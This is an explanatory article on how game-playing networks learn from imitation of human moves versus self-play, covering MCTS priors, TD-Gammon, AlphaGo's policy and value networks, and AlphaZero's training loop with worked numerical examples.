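# Move Prediction and Self-Play as Sources of Learned Planning in Game Networks

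## What separates learning to predict moves from learning by self-play?

A game-playing neural network is a program that takes a position from a game such as chess, Go or backgammon and outputs a move or an estimate of who will win. It learns its strategy through training, which gradually adjusts thousands or millions of numbers in the network, called weights, so that its outputs come closer to a set of examples. The examples may be moves chosen by someone else, usually strong human players or an existing program, which the network learns to predict. Or they may come from self-play, in which the network plays both sides of many games and learns from what happened.

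Learning to predict moves and learning by self-play can overlap. A program that plays against itself may run a search before each move and then train its network to predict which moves the search favored, so its training involves both.

### Networks and tree search

A policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. A value network estimates the result of the game from a position. Some programs combine both in one network with two outputs. A program can play using either output alone, by picking the most probable move or by scoring the position after each legal move and picking the move that leads to the best score.

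Most strong programs also search. They build a tree of possible moves, replies and further replies, and judge each first move by the positions it leads to. The full tree is far too big to search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, gives figures of about 35 legal moves per position and roughly 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. A value network makes the tree shallower by letting the search stop early and use an estimate. The search can also use a policy network to focus on the more likely moves, which makes the tree narrower.

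Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores such a tree one simulation at a time. For every move in the tree it stores a prior P (the policy network's probability for the move, from before the search has examined it), a visit count N (how many simulations have gone through the move) and a mean value Q. In AlphaGo a single simulation had four steps:

1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the search follows whichever move has the largest Q + u, then does the same in the next position, until it reaches the edge of the tree. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N).
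2. Expansion. The search adds the new position to the tree. The policy network processes it once, and its probabilities become the priors of the moves available there.
3. Evaluation. The value network estimates the result from the new position. AlphaGo mixed this estimate with the outcome of a rollout, a fast and rather weak playout to the end of the game; its successor AlphaGo Zero did without rollouts.
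4. Backup. The search goes back along the path it took, adds one to N for each move on it, and recomputes each Q as the mean of all evaluations below that move.

When the simulations run out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

To illustrate the selection rule, suppose White is in check in a chess game and has three legal replies. Move A steps aside with the king, B blocks the check, and C captures the checking piece but seems to lose the queen. Their priors are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Before any visits, the bonuses are in the same ratio, so the search tries A first. Later, it has visited A 11 times with a mean value of 0.55, B five times with 0.52, and C once with 0.70. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the bonuses are now 0.60/12, 0.30/6 and 0.10/2, all equal to 0.05. Adding them to the mean values gives 0.60, 0.57 and 0.75, so the next simulation goes to C. As a move's visits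 increase, its bonus shrinks towards zero and its selection depends mainly on its mean value, Q. A poor prior therefore slows the search, and if it is poor enough, the search may run out of simulations before it has adequately evaluated a good move.

### Four things a network can learn from

Suppose that in this position human players choose moves A, B and C 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, that an engine estimates their winning chances at 55, 52 and 70 percent, and that a search of 800 simulations visits them 100, 50 and 650 times. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical network that starts with the human frequencies, plays the position against itself 1,000 times and wins at the engine's rates.

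| Move | Human choices | Engine's score | Search visits | Wins and losses in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 100 (12.5%) | 330 and 270 |
| B | 30% | 52% | 50 (6.25%) | 156 and 144 |
| C | 10% | 70% | 650 (81.25%) | 70 and 30 |

Training on human moves is the simplest case. Each recorded game supplies one move as the right answer, which makes the training "supervised", and the update raises the network's probability for that move. Formally, the weights follow the gradient of log p(a|s), where p(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to move a in position s. Over many games the probabilities settle near 60, 30 and 10 percent. Supervised training to predict the move that a human or an engine chose is called behavioural cloning. If the network always plays its most probable move, it will play A and give up 15 percentage points of winning chances. More accurate prediction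 would not help, since a perfect predictor of these players also picks A.

An engine is a program that analyses positions by calculation. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the chess engine Stockfish scored positions by a weighted sum of handcrafted features such as material and king safety. It used those scores in an alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and skips branches that it can prove to be irrelevant. A network that learns to reproduce the engine's scores for the three moves learns that C is best and by how much. It also learns that A and B are nearly equal, although people choose A twice as often. If the training set holds only the engine's top move, the margins are lost and the target becomes 100 percent C, which is behavioural cloning with an engine in place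 of the human. Both methods are forms of distillation, the training of one network to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower system, so the network will also learn the engine's mistakes.

The program divides the visit counts by their total to get the training target, which is 12.5 percent for A, 6.25 for B and 81.25 for C. Visit counts exaggerate differences in value because the search keeps returning to whichever move looks best, so C leads A by 15 points but has 6.5 times as many visits. The counts can also partly reflect the prior. A has twice as many visits as B, although their scores differ by only three points.

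Training on a target like this requires a measure of how far the network's probabilities are from it, usually the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a target π and a network's output p, this is the sum over all moves a of π(a) × log(π(a)/p(a)). It is zero when the two distributions agree, and its value depends on which comes first. With the search's distribution as π and the human one as p, it is about 1.41 in natural logarithms; swapping them gives about 1.20. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero's move probabilities by minimising the cross-entropy, −Σ π(a) log p(a), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence only by a term that the network cannot affect, so minimising one minimises the other.

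A game's result gives a network much less information to learn from than its moves do. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, a study of self-play in backgammon, Tesauro (1992) estimated that each game provides one bit of information, or two if the program also tracks double wins, and that a network with several thousand weights would need tens of thousands of games. AlphaGo's rule for training a policy on results raises the probability of every move the winner made and lowers that of every move the loser made, whether or not the move was good.

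In the example, wins minus losses come to +60 for A, +12 for B and +40 for C. Although A has the highest score, the overall update favors C, because probabilities must sum to one and raising one move lowers the others. Each move's score is therefore reduced by its current probability times the total score of 112 (67.2 for A, 33.6 for B and 11.2 for C), which leaves −7.2 for A, −21.6 for B and +28.8 for C. It takes many games to get this result. C was played in only 100 of the 1,000 games, and it lost 30 of those, after which the update made it less likely.

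A value network that learned from the same games would estimate White's chances at 55.6 percent, since White won 556 of them. That estimate is right for a player who chooses moves the way this network currently does. A player who always plays C would win 70 percent of the time, and the value network's estimate would approach that figure only as the policy improved.

Self-play can use either of the last two signals. Outcome-trained self-play updates the policy using wins and losses. Search-trained self-play trains the policy to predict the visit counts of its own tree search. This is still supervised prediction, the same operation as behavioural cloning, but the labels improve as the network and its search improve.

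Researchers can measure the resulting player's strength only by having it play games. They usually report strength on the Elo scale, on which a player rated d points above its opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76 percent, and a lead of 230 points gives about 79 percent. The scale has no fixed zero, and a rating describes a player only relative to the pool of opponents it played, so ratings from an online chess site and a laboratory's internal tournament cannot be compared directly.

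### Why strong play does not reveal how a network chooses

A network that plays C might have chosen it in different ways. It may have stored a heuristic, a rule of thumb that depends only on the current position. For example, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a network could recognise a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, from its geometry and play it because forks are often good. Or the network may use look-ahead, which means that it internally represents future moves (the queen sacrifice, the recapture, the move that wins the queen back) and uses them to choose the present one. If it also compares several lines of play, it performs internal search. Look-ahead and internal search would both take place inside the network's own layers, whereas MCTS is ordinary code that calls the network from outside.

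All three can produce the same move. A large enough stock of heuristics might find C in most positions of this type, including positions absent from the training data, so a high rating is compatible with any of the three. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues more generally that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs internally and can't be determined from its behaviour alone. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well because a human designer searched for a design that would, but the cap itself does no searching.

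Mesa-optimization occurs when training produces a network that itself runs an optimization process, searching possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the network. Jenner and colleagues report look-ahead in the policy network of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. They cite the possible risks of mesa-optimization and suggest studying them on a small scale in such networks.

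### Neurogammon and TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM compared learning from expert moves with learning from self-play in backgammon about 25 years before AlphaGo Zero. His first program, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games. Its input included a description of the board and some handcrafted features that encoded concepts human experts use. In 1989 it won the backgammon event at the First Computer Olympiad in London with five wins and no losses. According to *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989), no learning program had won a tournament before.

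TD-Gammon, a value network, started from random weights and learned by playing both sides of its own games. It scored the position after each legal move and played the move with the best score. After each move, temporal-difference (TD) training nudged the network's estimates for earlier positions towards its estimate for the next one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. Wins and losses therefore affected the estimates for early positions through the estimates for later ones. None of the training targets came from tree search.

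Neurogammon and TD-Gammon differ in more than their training signal, so cleaner evidence comes from an experiment in which Tesauro gave self-play and expert-trained networks the same plain description of the board. The expert-trained networks learned from more than 15,000 positions using the method Tesauro devised in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, which trains a network to predict which of two moves an expert prefers. They agreed with expert choices on 500 test positions more often than the self-play networks did, but they were weaker in actual games. Over 10,000 games against Gammontool, a commercial-standard program, the best self-play network won 66.2 percent and the best expert-trained network won 59.4 percent. The self-play network also won 55 percent of another 10,000 games played directly against the expert-trained network.

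Closer agreement with experts had not meant stronger play, and Tesauro offered an explanation. The expert-trained networks had learned a quiet, blocking style, which often led to complicated positions that they could not evaluate. The self-play networks tended towards running and tactical fights, and they had trained on the positions that this style produced. Wiering, Patist and Mannen (2005) describe the same weakness in terms of training, since a program that only watches experts never gets to test the moves it would choose itself.

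Accurate estimates of the winning chances do not guarantee good moves. In an example of Tesauro's, two moves have true winning chances of 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates them at 0.842 and 0.843 is off by at most 0.004 but picks the worse move. A second network, with estimates of 0.719 and 0.621, is much less accurate but picks the better move. TD-Gammon resembled the second network. Tesauro (1995) reported in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that its errors were a tenth of a point or more, but that they mostly cancelled out because the positions being compared were so similar.

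Self-play accounts for only part of TD-Gammon's fame. The best network trained from the plain board description matched Neurogammon but did not surpass it. A version with Neurogammon's handcrafted features won 71 percent against Gammontool, compared with Neurogammon's 65 percent, and was still improving. By these figures, the features contributed about as much as the change in training signal. Version 1.0, which used the features, lost 13 points over 51 games against three world-class players. Later versions also searched two moves deep during play, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

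Even so, TD-Gammon found plays that imitation would have missed. For about 30 years, experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of building a strong point. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rear pieces higher. Tournament players tried splitting, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared. A network trained on the older expert games would have learned to slot, for the same reason that the network trained on human moves in the chess example learns to play A.

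Backgammon may have been unusually well suited to self-play. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair produced a competitive player from a network of similar design without temporal-difference learning. They started with a champion whose weights were all zero and improved it by simple hill-climbing, in which the champion plays slightly altered challengers. The dice probably helped, because they push the players into varied positions whatever their strategy. Tesauro warned that in a game without chance, such as chess or Go, a network playing itself might explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works well enough against itself. Researchers had already seen this happen in checkers and Go.

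## Why did AlphaGo search better with the policy that imitated humans?

Unlike TD-Gammon, which began self-play from random weights, AlphaGo began with a policy network that its developers had trained to imitate strong human players. They then improved a copy of that network through self-play and used the improved copy's games to train a value network. The copy easily beat the original when the two played without search, but AlphaGo's tree search played better with the original's move probabilities as priors than with the copy's.

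### Learning from human moves

Silver and colleagues trained a 13-layer network to predict the human's move in about 30 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. The players were ranked 6 to 9 dan, the server's upper grades. This training, known as behavioural cloning, took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors. The network predicted 57.0 percent of the human moves in positions outside its training set, compared with 44.4 percent for the best result from any other research group at the time.

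The 57.0 percent accuracy came from a slow version that averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. The version used in AlphaGo's matches was smaller, skipped the averaging and scored 55.4 percent. When the two played each other without search, the slow version won 69 percent of the games. Inside AlphaGo's search it won only 5 percent, because each evaluation took more than eleven times as long.

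So a stronger network can make the search weaker if it is slow. Speed does not explain the self-play policy's result, though, because that policy had exactly the same structure as the imitation policy. Among imitation networks of equal speed, those that played better also helped the search more. The team trained versions of the match network on fewer input features. The least accurate version predicted 47.6 percent of human moves, and against the match network it won 25 percent of games without search and 15 percent with it. Versions with accuracy in between had win rates in between, both with and without search.

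AlphaGo also used a much cruder policy for its rollouts. It predicted only 24.2 percent of human moves but took two microseconds to choose a move.

### Learning from wins and losses

The self-play policy started with the imitation policy's weights. In each game it faced an opponent drawn at random from a pool of its own earlier versions, and every 500 updates the team added the current version to the pool. This was meant to prevent the problem Tesauro had warned of, a strategy that works only against itself. The winner's moves counted as +1 and the loser's as −1, and the policy-gradient rule adjusted the move probabilities accordingly. Training ran for 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, and took one day.

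The policy network trained by self-play won more than 80 percent of its games against the imitation policy, a lead of at least 240 Elo points. It also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move, while the policy network used no search.

Silver and colleagues compare this 85 percent with 11 percent for the best earlier network trained only on human moves. That was a 12-layer network from *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014), and AlphaGo's own imitation policy was far better. Playing without search in the team's internal tournament, AlphaGo's imitation policy won 55 percent of its games against the same version of Pachi running 400,000 simulations per move. It would presumably have done at least as well against Pachi with a quarter of the simulations,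 so self-play probably accounts for at most 30 points of the 74-point difference.

The new policy beat the policy it started from, but as *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) points out, the training condition concerns results against one particular strategy and guarantees nothing against others. The games against Pachi are some reassurance, since Pachi took no part in the training. But they measure how well the policy chooses its own moves, while the search uses a prior to suggest moves for both sides in every position it reaches.

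### Why the value network needed self-play games

The value network learned by regression. Each update moved its estimate for a position towards the game's actual result, to reduce the squared difference between the two. The team first trained it on complete human games, and it memorized them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones.

Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share one result. The KGS data has roughly 184 positions per game, so its 30 million positions contained only 160,000 separate results. A network that can recognise a game from its stones can recall who won without learning to judge the position. The team therefore generated more than 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. The training error rose slightly to 0.226, but the test error was 0.234, close enough to show that the network no longer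 relied on memory.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) faced the same problem in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They estimated that even on a small 9×9 board, a value network needs more than 100,000 independent samples to avoid severe overfitting. Their tree search was too slow to play that many games, so they used games played by a policy network alone. They also trained one network to output both the policy and the value, partly because this made overfitting less likely.

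Any fast policy, including the imitation policy, could have supplied AlphaGo with millions of separate games. But Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo played better with a value network trained on the self-play policy's results than with one trained on the imitation policy's. As the chess example showed, a value network's estimates are right only for the player whose games it learned from. The search needs estimates of how a game would end under good play, and a stronger player's results are closer to that.

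The imitation policy also helped generate these games. For each game, the program drew a random number U between 1 and 450. The imitation policy played the first U − 1 moves, the program chose move U at random, and the self-play policy played the rest. The training example was the position just after the random move, together with the game's final result. Silver and colleagues used the imitation policy and the random move to make the positions more varied. The imitation policy thus helped produce the positions, and the stronger self-play policy played them out. AlphaGo's search divided the work similarly, with the imitation policy proposing moves and the value network evaluating the positions they led to.

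The finished value network was nearly as accurate as averaging many playouts by the self-play policy, and used 15,000 times less computation.

### What the prior was worth

Silver and colleagues measured how much each component contributed by removing it and replaying the tournament at five seconds per move. When they took out the policy network, the search got its priors from a simple "tree policy" built from small patterns of stones. AlphaGo normally used the tree policy only as a placeholder until the network's output arrived.

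| Source of priors | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | Yes | Yes | 2890 |
| Imitation policy | No | Yes | 2416 |
| Imitation policy | Yes | No | 2177 |
| Tree policy | Yes | Yes | 2077 |
| Tree policy | Yes | No | 1655 |
| Tree policy | No | Yes | 1457 |
| Imitation policy alone, no search | No | No | 1517 |

Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, more than removing either the value network or the rollouts. With all its components on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A version running on many machines then beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played at a faster time limit.

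None of the seven versions in the table takes its priors from the self-play policy. Silver and colleagues state that the imitation policy did better in the search, but they give no win rate or rating for that comparison or for the one between the two value networks. They explain the result as "presumably" due to humans choosing a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one. This mechanism is sound, but the explanation is a conjecture about a difference of unknown size, because they do not report how widely either policy spread its probabilities.

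### How a small prior delays a good move

The selection rule in the previous section left out one factor. AlphaGo multiplies the bonus by the square root of the position's total visits, so u = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N), where c is a constant. The bonus of an untried move therefore keeps growing as the search visits other moves.

Suppose c is 1, the leading move has a mean value of 0.5, and an untried move counts as 0, on AlphaGo's scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If we ignore the leader's own bonus, the search first tries the other move once P × √(total visits) exceeds 0.5, which takes about (0.5/P)² simulations. That is about 6 simulations for a prior of 0.2 and 10,000 for a prior of 0.005, so a prior 40 times smaller makes the wait 1,600 times longer. Including the leader's bonus raises the waits to about 13 and 10,400 simulations if these are the only two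 moves.

AlphaGo's constant was 5, which divides the simple estimates by 25, so the move with a prior of 0.005 would get its first visit after 400 simulations. This delay hardly matters at the root of the tree, because AlphaGo's 40 search threads could each run about 1,000 rollouts per second, for a total of up to 200,000 simulations in five seconds. A narrow prior is most likely to cause errors deeper in the tree, where a position several moves down may get only 300 visits during the whole search. If the opponent's best reply there has a prior of 0.005, the search never tries it and overestimates the line leading to that position.

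Behavioural cloning tends to give some probability to the replies that humans play, because the network's probabilities settle near the human frequencies. Maddison and colleagues found that the expert's move was among their network's ten most probable moves in 94 percent of positions. A search could therefore consider only ten of the roughly 250 legal moves and still usually include the expert's.

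Training on results has no such resting point. Suppose two moves win 55 and 54 percent of the time. A policy that plays the better one with probability p wins 54 + p percent, so it gains from every increase in p up to 1. The second move is nearly as good, so a search should examine it, but a policy playing alone loses slightly by giving it any probability. AlphaGo's self-play policy trained for only a day from human-like weights, so it may not have gone far toward always choosing a single move. Silver and colleagues do not report how far it went.

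### Would softening the self-play policy have closed the gap?

If the self-play policy's only fault was overconfidence, raising its temperature would fix it. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so values of T above 1 make the probabilities more even. If two moves have probabilities of 0.995 and 0.005, a temperature of 2 increases the smaller one to about 0.066. On the simple estimate with c = 1, the search then first visits that move after 57 simulations instead of 10,000.

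However, softening a policy cannot restore information that training has destroyed. Suppose a Go policy gives 0.751 to its top move and 0.001 to each of the other 249 legal moves, only one of which is good. A temperature of 2 lowers the top move to about 0.10 and raises each of the others, good or bad, to only 0.0036. The search would then waste much of its time on bad moves and still need about 19,000 simulations to reach the good one. Whether softening would have helped AlphaGo therefore depends on whether the self-play policy still ranked reasonable alternatives above hopeless ones.

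Training on results may damage this ranking. In *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*, Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019) describe the problem in Yavalath, a board game in which four in a row wins but three in a row loses if it comes first. Their program added features to its policy during training, and often added "makes three in a row" before "makes four in a row". It learned to avoid threes, and since a winning four also contains a three, the winning moves got probabilities near zero. When the program later added the feature for four in a row, the policy barely changed, because a policy-gradient update is proportional to the move's current probability.

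If a move has probability 0.005 and is worth 0.4 more than the policy's average, the average push on its score from self-play is 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002. If 30 percent of expert players choose that move, behavioural cloning pushes its score up by 0.30 − 0.005 = 0.295. A good move that lost most of its probability early in AlphaGo's self-play would therefore have been slow to regain it.

AlphaGo adjusted the imitation policy's probabilities before using them as priors. Silver and colleagues list a "softmax temperature" of 0.67. They write it as an exponent on the policy, which would make the probabilities more even, but a temperature below 1 usually makes them sharper. Either way, the program's settings could be tuned to suit a particular prior, but Silver and colleagues do not report tuning the temperature or the constant c separately for the self-play policy. If they compared the two policies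 using settings chosen for the imitation policy, those settings may explain part of the gap.

The Hex experiments of Anthony and colleagues show how much such tuning can matter. They saw no reason why the best bonus should be proportional to the network's probability, so they chose the temperature that made their search strongest. This was 0.1, which makes the prior much sharper than the network's own output. At that temperature, a move twice as probable as another gets a prior about 1,000 times as large. More breadth is evidently not always better. But their search could work well with a narrow prior, as AlphaGo's could not, because their network had learned from the visit counts of a search, which already include much exploration, and their selection rule had a separate exploration term that guaranteed every move at the root at least one visit.

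### Rival explanations

Soemers and colleagues ran the closest parallel experiment. They trained pairs of simple policies through self-play with tree search. One policy in each pair learned to predict the search's visit counts, and the other learned by policy gradient from the search's value estimates. The policy-gradient version was at least as strong in direct play, often clearly stronger, and concentrated its probability on fewer moves. They then used each policy to choose moves in the rollouts of a tree search and tested both searches against a standard one.

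Search worked better with the weaker policy than with the stronger one in eight of ten tests and equally well in the other two. The win rates were 28 percent against 18 in Gomoku and 76.5 percent against 63 in Knightthrough, a game played only with chess knights. Most of the other differences were small. The result resembles AlphaGo's, but these searches differed only in their rollout policy and took their priors from the same visit-count policy. Soemers and colleagues suggest that rollouts are more informative when the two sides' mistakes balance out, an explanation that doesn't directly apply to priors. The experiment confirms that a stronger policy can be less useful to a search, but it doesn't show that narrow priors were AlphaGo's problem.

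They also make an argument that could explain AlphaGo's result without appealing to breadth. A policy trained on the results of its own games learns to avoid positions that it plays badly. Suppose a sacrifice wins, but only if the player finds several difficult moves afterwards. A policy playing without search will usually miss them, lose, and learn not to sacrifice. That lesson is correct for the policy playing alone but wrong for a tree search that could find the difficult moves. Raising the temperature would not fix this, because the policy has learned to rank the sacrifice low. Strong human players can calculate, so their choices include lines that depend on accurate play later. A policy that imitates them learns those choices even when it could not play the later moves accurately itself.

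Another possibility is that the self-play policy worked poorly with this particular value network, regardless of how good a prior it was in general. The value network estimates the result if both sides continue as the self-play policy would. If that policy gives a strong reply too low a probability, the value network's estimates will tend to fail to account for that reply too. Priors from the same policy would then steer the search away from the reply that could correct the mistake, while priors from human games might not.

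Imitation does not guarantee a broad prior either. In *SL vs RL*, on the TalkChess forum, trulses (2019) replied to a programmer whose chess network had learned from recorded games. When the network's king was in check from a queen it could capture, the network gave the winning capture a probability of about 0.005 and ordinary king moves probabilities such as 0.25 and 0.12. The programmer reasoned that players in sensible games almost never give check with a queen that can be taken, so training never rewarded the capture. trulses suggested training the network to spread its probabilities more widely, and using a higher temperature as a stopgap. This is one programmer's report, but a tree search constantly reaches positions that no sensible player would allow, and human games offer little guidance in those positions.

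The breadth conjecture remains plausible and fits the selection rule. One test would be to run the same search with the self-play policy at a range of temperatures and see whether any of them matched the imitation policy. In 2026, researchers working on chess tried to preserve a prior's breadth during further training. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, showed that a good prior doesn't have to come from people, since its priors came from a network that had seen no human games. That network learned its move probabilities from the visit counts of its own search, and its estimate of the game's result from wins and losses.

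## What does a network learn from when AlphaZero plays itself?

AlphaGo Zero starts with random weights and the rules of Go. AlphaZero is a more general version that also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Each program uses tree search to play games against itself and trains a single network on those games. The network outputs move probabilities and an estimate of the game's result. Wins and losses affect the move probabilities mainly through the search, which relies on that estimate.

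### The training loop

In AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues repeated four steps:

1. Search. From each position s, the program runs 1,600 simulations, with the network's move probabilities as priors and its value estimates for new positions.
2. Play. It divides the visit counts by their total to get a distribution π. For the first 30 moves it picks a move at random according to π, so that the games differ, and after that it plays the most visited move.
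3. Record. When the game is over, the program stores each position with its π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. Train. It draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the weights to bring the move probabilities p closer to π and the value estimate v closer to z.

The training minimises this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

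The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's distribution and the network's. The third, c‖θ‖², is a small penalty on large weights that helps prevent overfitting, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and c is 0.0001.

If π gave probability 1 to a single recorded move, the second term would become −log p(a), the loss for behavioural cloning. Silver and colleagues used this loss to train a network on human games for comparison. AlphaGo Zero's policy training differs only in that its targets come from its own search.

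AlphaGo Zero also tested each new version of the network before using it. After every 1,000 training steps, the new version played 400 games against the best one so far, and it was used to generate training games only if it won more than 55 percent. In AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues dropped this test and always used the latest weights. They also halved the search to 800 simulations per move. They used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPU chips to play the games and 64 second-generation chips to train the network. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours and overtook Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish at one minute per move, it won 28 games and drew 72.

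### One update, worked through

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a search of 800 simulations visits them 80, 120 and 600 times. The target is then 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75. The cross-entropy is 0.10 × 0.69 + 0.15 × 1.20 + 0.75 × 1.61, or about 1.46 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A network that matched the target would still have a loss of about 0.73, because the target is spread over three moves. Training can remove only the remaining 0.73, which is the KL divergence from the target to the network's probabilities.

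The network computes a score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. The update pushes each score up or down according to the target minus the current probability, which is −0.40 for A, −0.15 for B and +0.55 for C. If the program could add these amounts directly to the scores, the probabilities would become 0.36, 0.27 and 0.37, and the loss would fall to about 1.05. In practice, training changes weights that affect every position, so it takes much smaller steps and needs many of them.

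If the program plays C and loses the game, the policy's target for C is still 0.75. The loss affects only the value target, which is −1. If the network had estimated the position at 0.2, its squared error is 1.44 and the update lowers the estimate. AlphaGo's policy-gradient rule would have made C less likely after the same loss. In AlphaGo Zero, C becomes less likely only if later searches, using the corrected values, visit it less.

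The full distribution is also a better target than the most visited move alone. Anthony and colleagues tested this in Hex by training two networks on the same 100,000 searches, one to predict the chosen move and the other to predict the visit counts. Their error rates in predicting the search's move were similar, at 47.0 and 47.7 percent, but the network trained on visit counts was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly equally good, their visit counts are close, so training on visit counts penalises a network only slightly for confusing them. Training on the chosen move alone penalises this harmless mistake as heavily as a blunder.

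### Why the search usually improves on its prior

The search can correct the network's initial assessment of a move because it also evaluates the positions that follow. When a simulation reaches the end of the game, the rules give the exact result. Otherwise, the search relies on value estimates, which contain errors. Silver and colleagues argue that these errors tend to cancel out when the search averages over many positions. Alpha-beta search takes the best estimate for each side instead of an average, so it can carry the largest errors back to the root.

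Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, described the improvement mathematically. They showed that the visit counts approximate the distribution y that maximises

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(prior, y)

The first term is the average value of a move drawn from y, as estimated by the search. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. Its weight λ is c√N / (|A| + N), where c is the constant in the selection rule, N is the number of simulations and |A| is the number of legal moves, so the penalty weakens roughly in proportion to 1/√N. AlphaZero's selection rule was a handcrafted heuristic, but Grill and colleagues proved that it sends each simulation to the move where increasing the visit count would raise the average value minus the penalty fastest. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes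 the solution more simply as the distribution that makes the mean value plus the bonus essentially equal for all moves.

In the example, if c is 1, the visit counts imply that C is worth about 0.17 more than A and 0.06 more than B, on the scale from −1 to 1. If these values stayed fixed, the best distribution would change with the number of simulations like this:

| Simulations | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
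| None (the prior) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 8 | 37.7% | 32.8% | 29.5% |
| 80 | 25.1% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| 800 | 10% | 15% | 75% |
| 8,000 | 3.3% | 5.3% | 91.4% |

Keeping the prior would incur no penalty, so the best distribution always has at least as high an average value as the prior. With 800 simulations, the average rises by about 0.08. But this guarantee applies only to the search's estimated values. If the search overrates C by 0.2, the new distribution's true average value is about 0.03 lower than the prior's, and training on it weakens the policy.

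Such errors are common early in training. With random weights, the value estimates are little more than noise, and the search has reliable information only where it reaches the end of the game. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero still played mainly to capture stones, as human beginners do, and after ten it favored a weak corner move. It could correct these habits because its value estimates were trained on the results of complete games, regardless of what the search had predicted. Silver and colleagues report that its strength rose smoothly throughout.

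### Too few simulations

A short search can produce poor training targets even when the value estimates are good. Grill and colleagues give three reasons. If the search finds a strong continuation late, the move's estimated value changes at once, but its visit count needs many more simulations to reflect the change. The visit counts are also coarse, since each move's share of eight simulations can only be a multiple of 12.5 percent. Finally, if the search never visits a move, it cannot find out that the move is good.

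They tested the effect with a small version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches using a learned model instead of the given rules. The main test was the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions. When they replaced the visit counts with the exact solution of the optimization problem, the program did much better at five simulations per move. Most of that gain came from using the exact solution as the training target. At about 24 simulations or more, the two versions performed similarly.

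Grill and colleagues expected their findings to apply to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which use the same search procedure, but they did not test board games. If what matters is the number of simulations per available move, AlphaGo Zero probably ran enough. It ran about six for each of Go's roughly 250 legal moves, and MuZero needed only slightly more than one per action.

AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25 percent, so that the search may visit moves with very low priors. Most of the noise falls on a few moves. If a move with a prior of 0.001 receives a tenth of the noise, its prior for that search rises to about 0.026. If the search then finds that the move is good, its visits count toward the training target, and training raises the move's probability in future searches. Self-play trained on game outcomes raises the probability of such moves much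 more slowly.

### Expert Iteration

Anthony and colleagues independently developed the same approach and described it in a general form called Expert Iteration. A slow "expert" plans, and a fast "apprentice" learns to imitate it. In each round, the apprentice plays games to generate positions, the expert analyses them, and a new apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices. The new apprentice then guides the next expert. In AlphaGo Zero, the expert is the tree search and the apprentice is the network.

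Each new apprentice can at best match the expert it imitates, so a round helps only if the expert is stronger than the last apprentice and the new apprentice captures enough of that advantage. If the expert never improved, the method would be ordinary imitation, and the apprentice could get no stronger than the expert. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies the method as approximate policy iteration, a standard approach in reinforcement learning that repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it. Here each improvement comes from searching several moves ahead instead of one.

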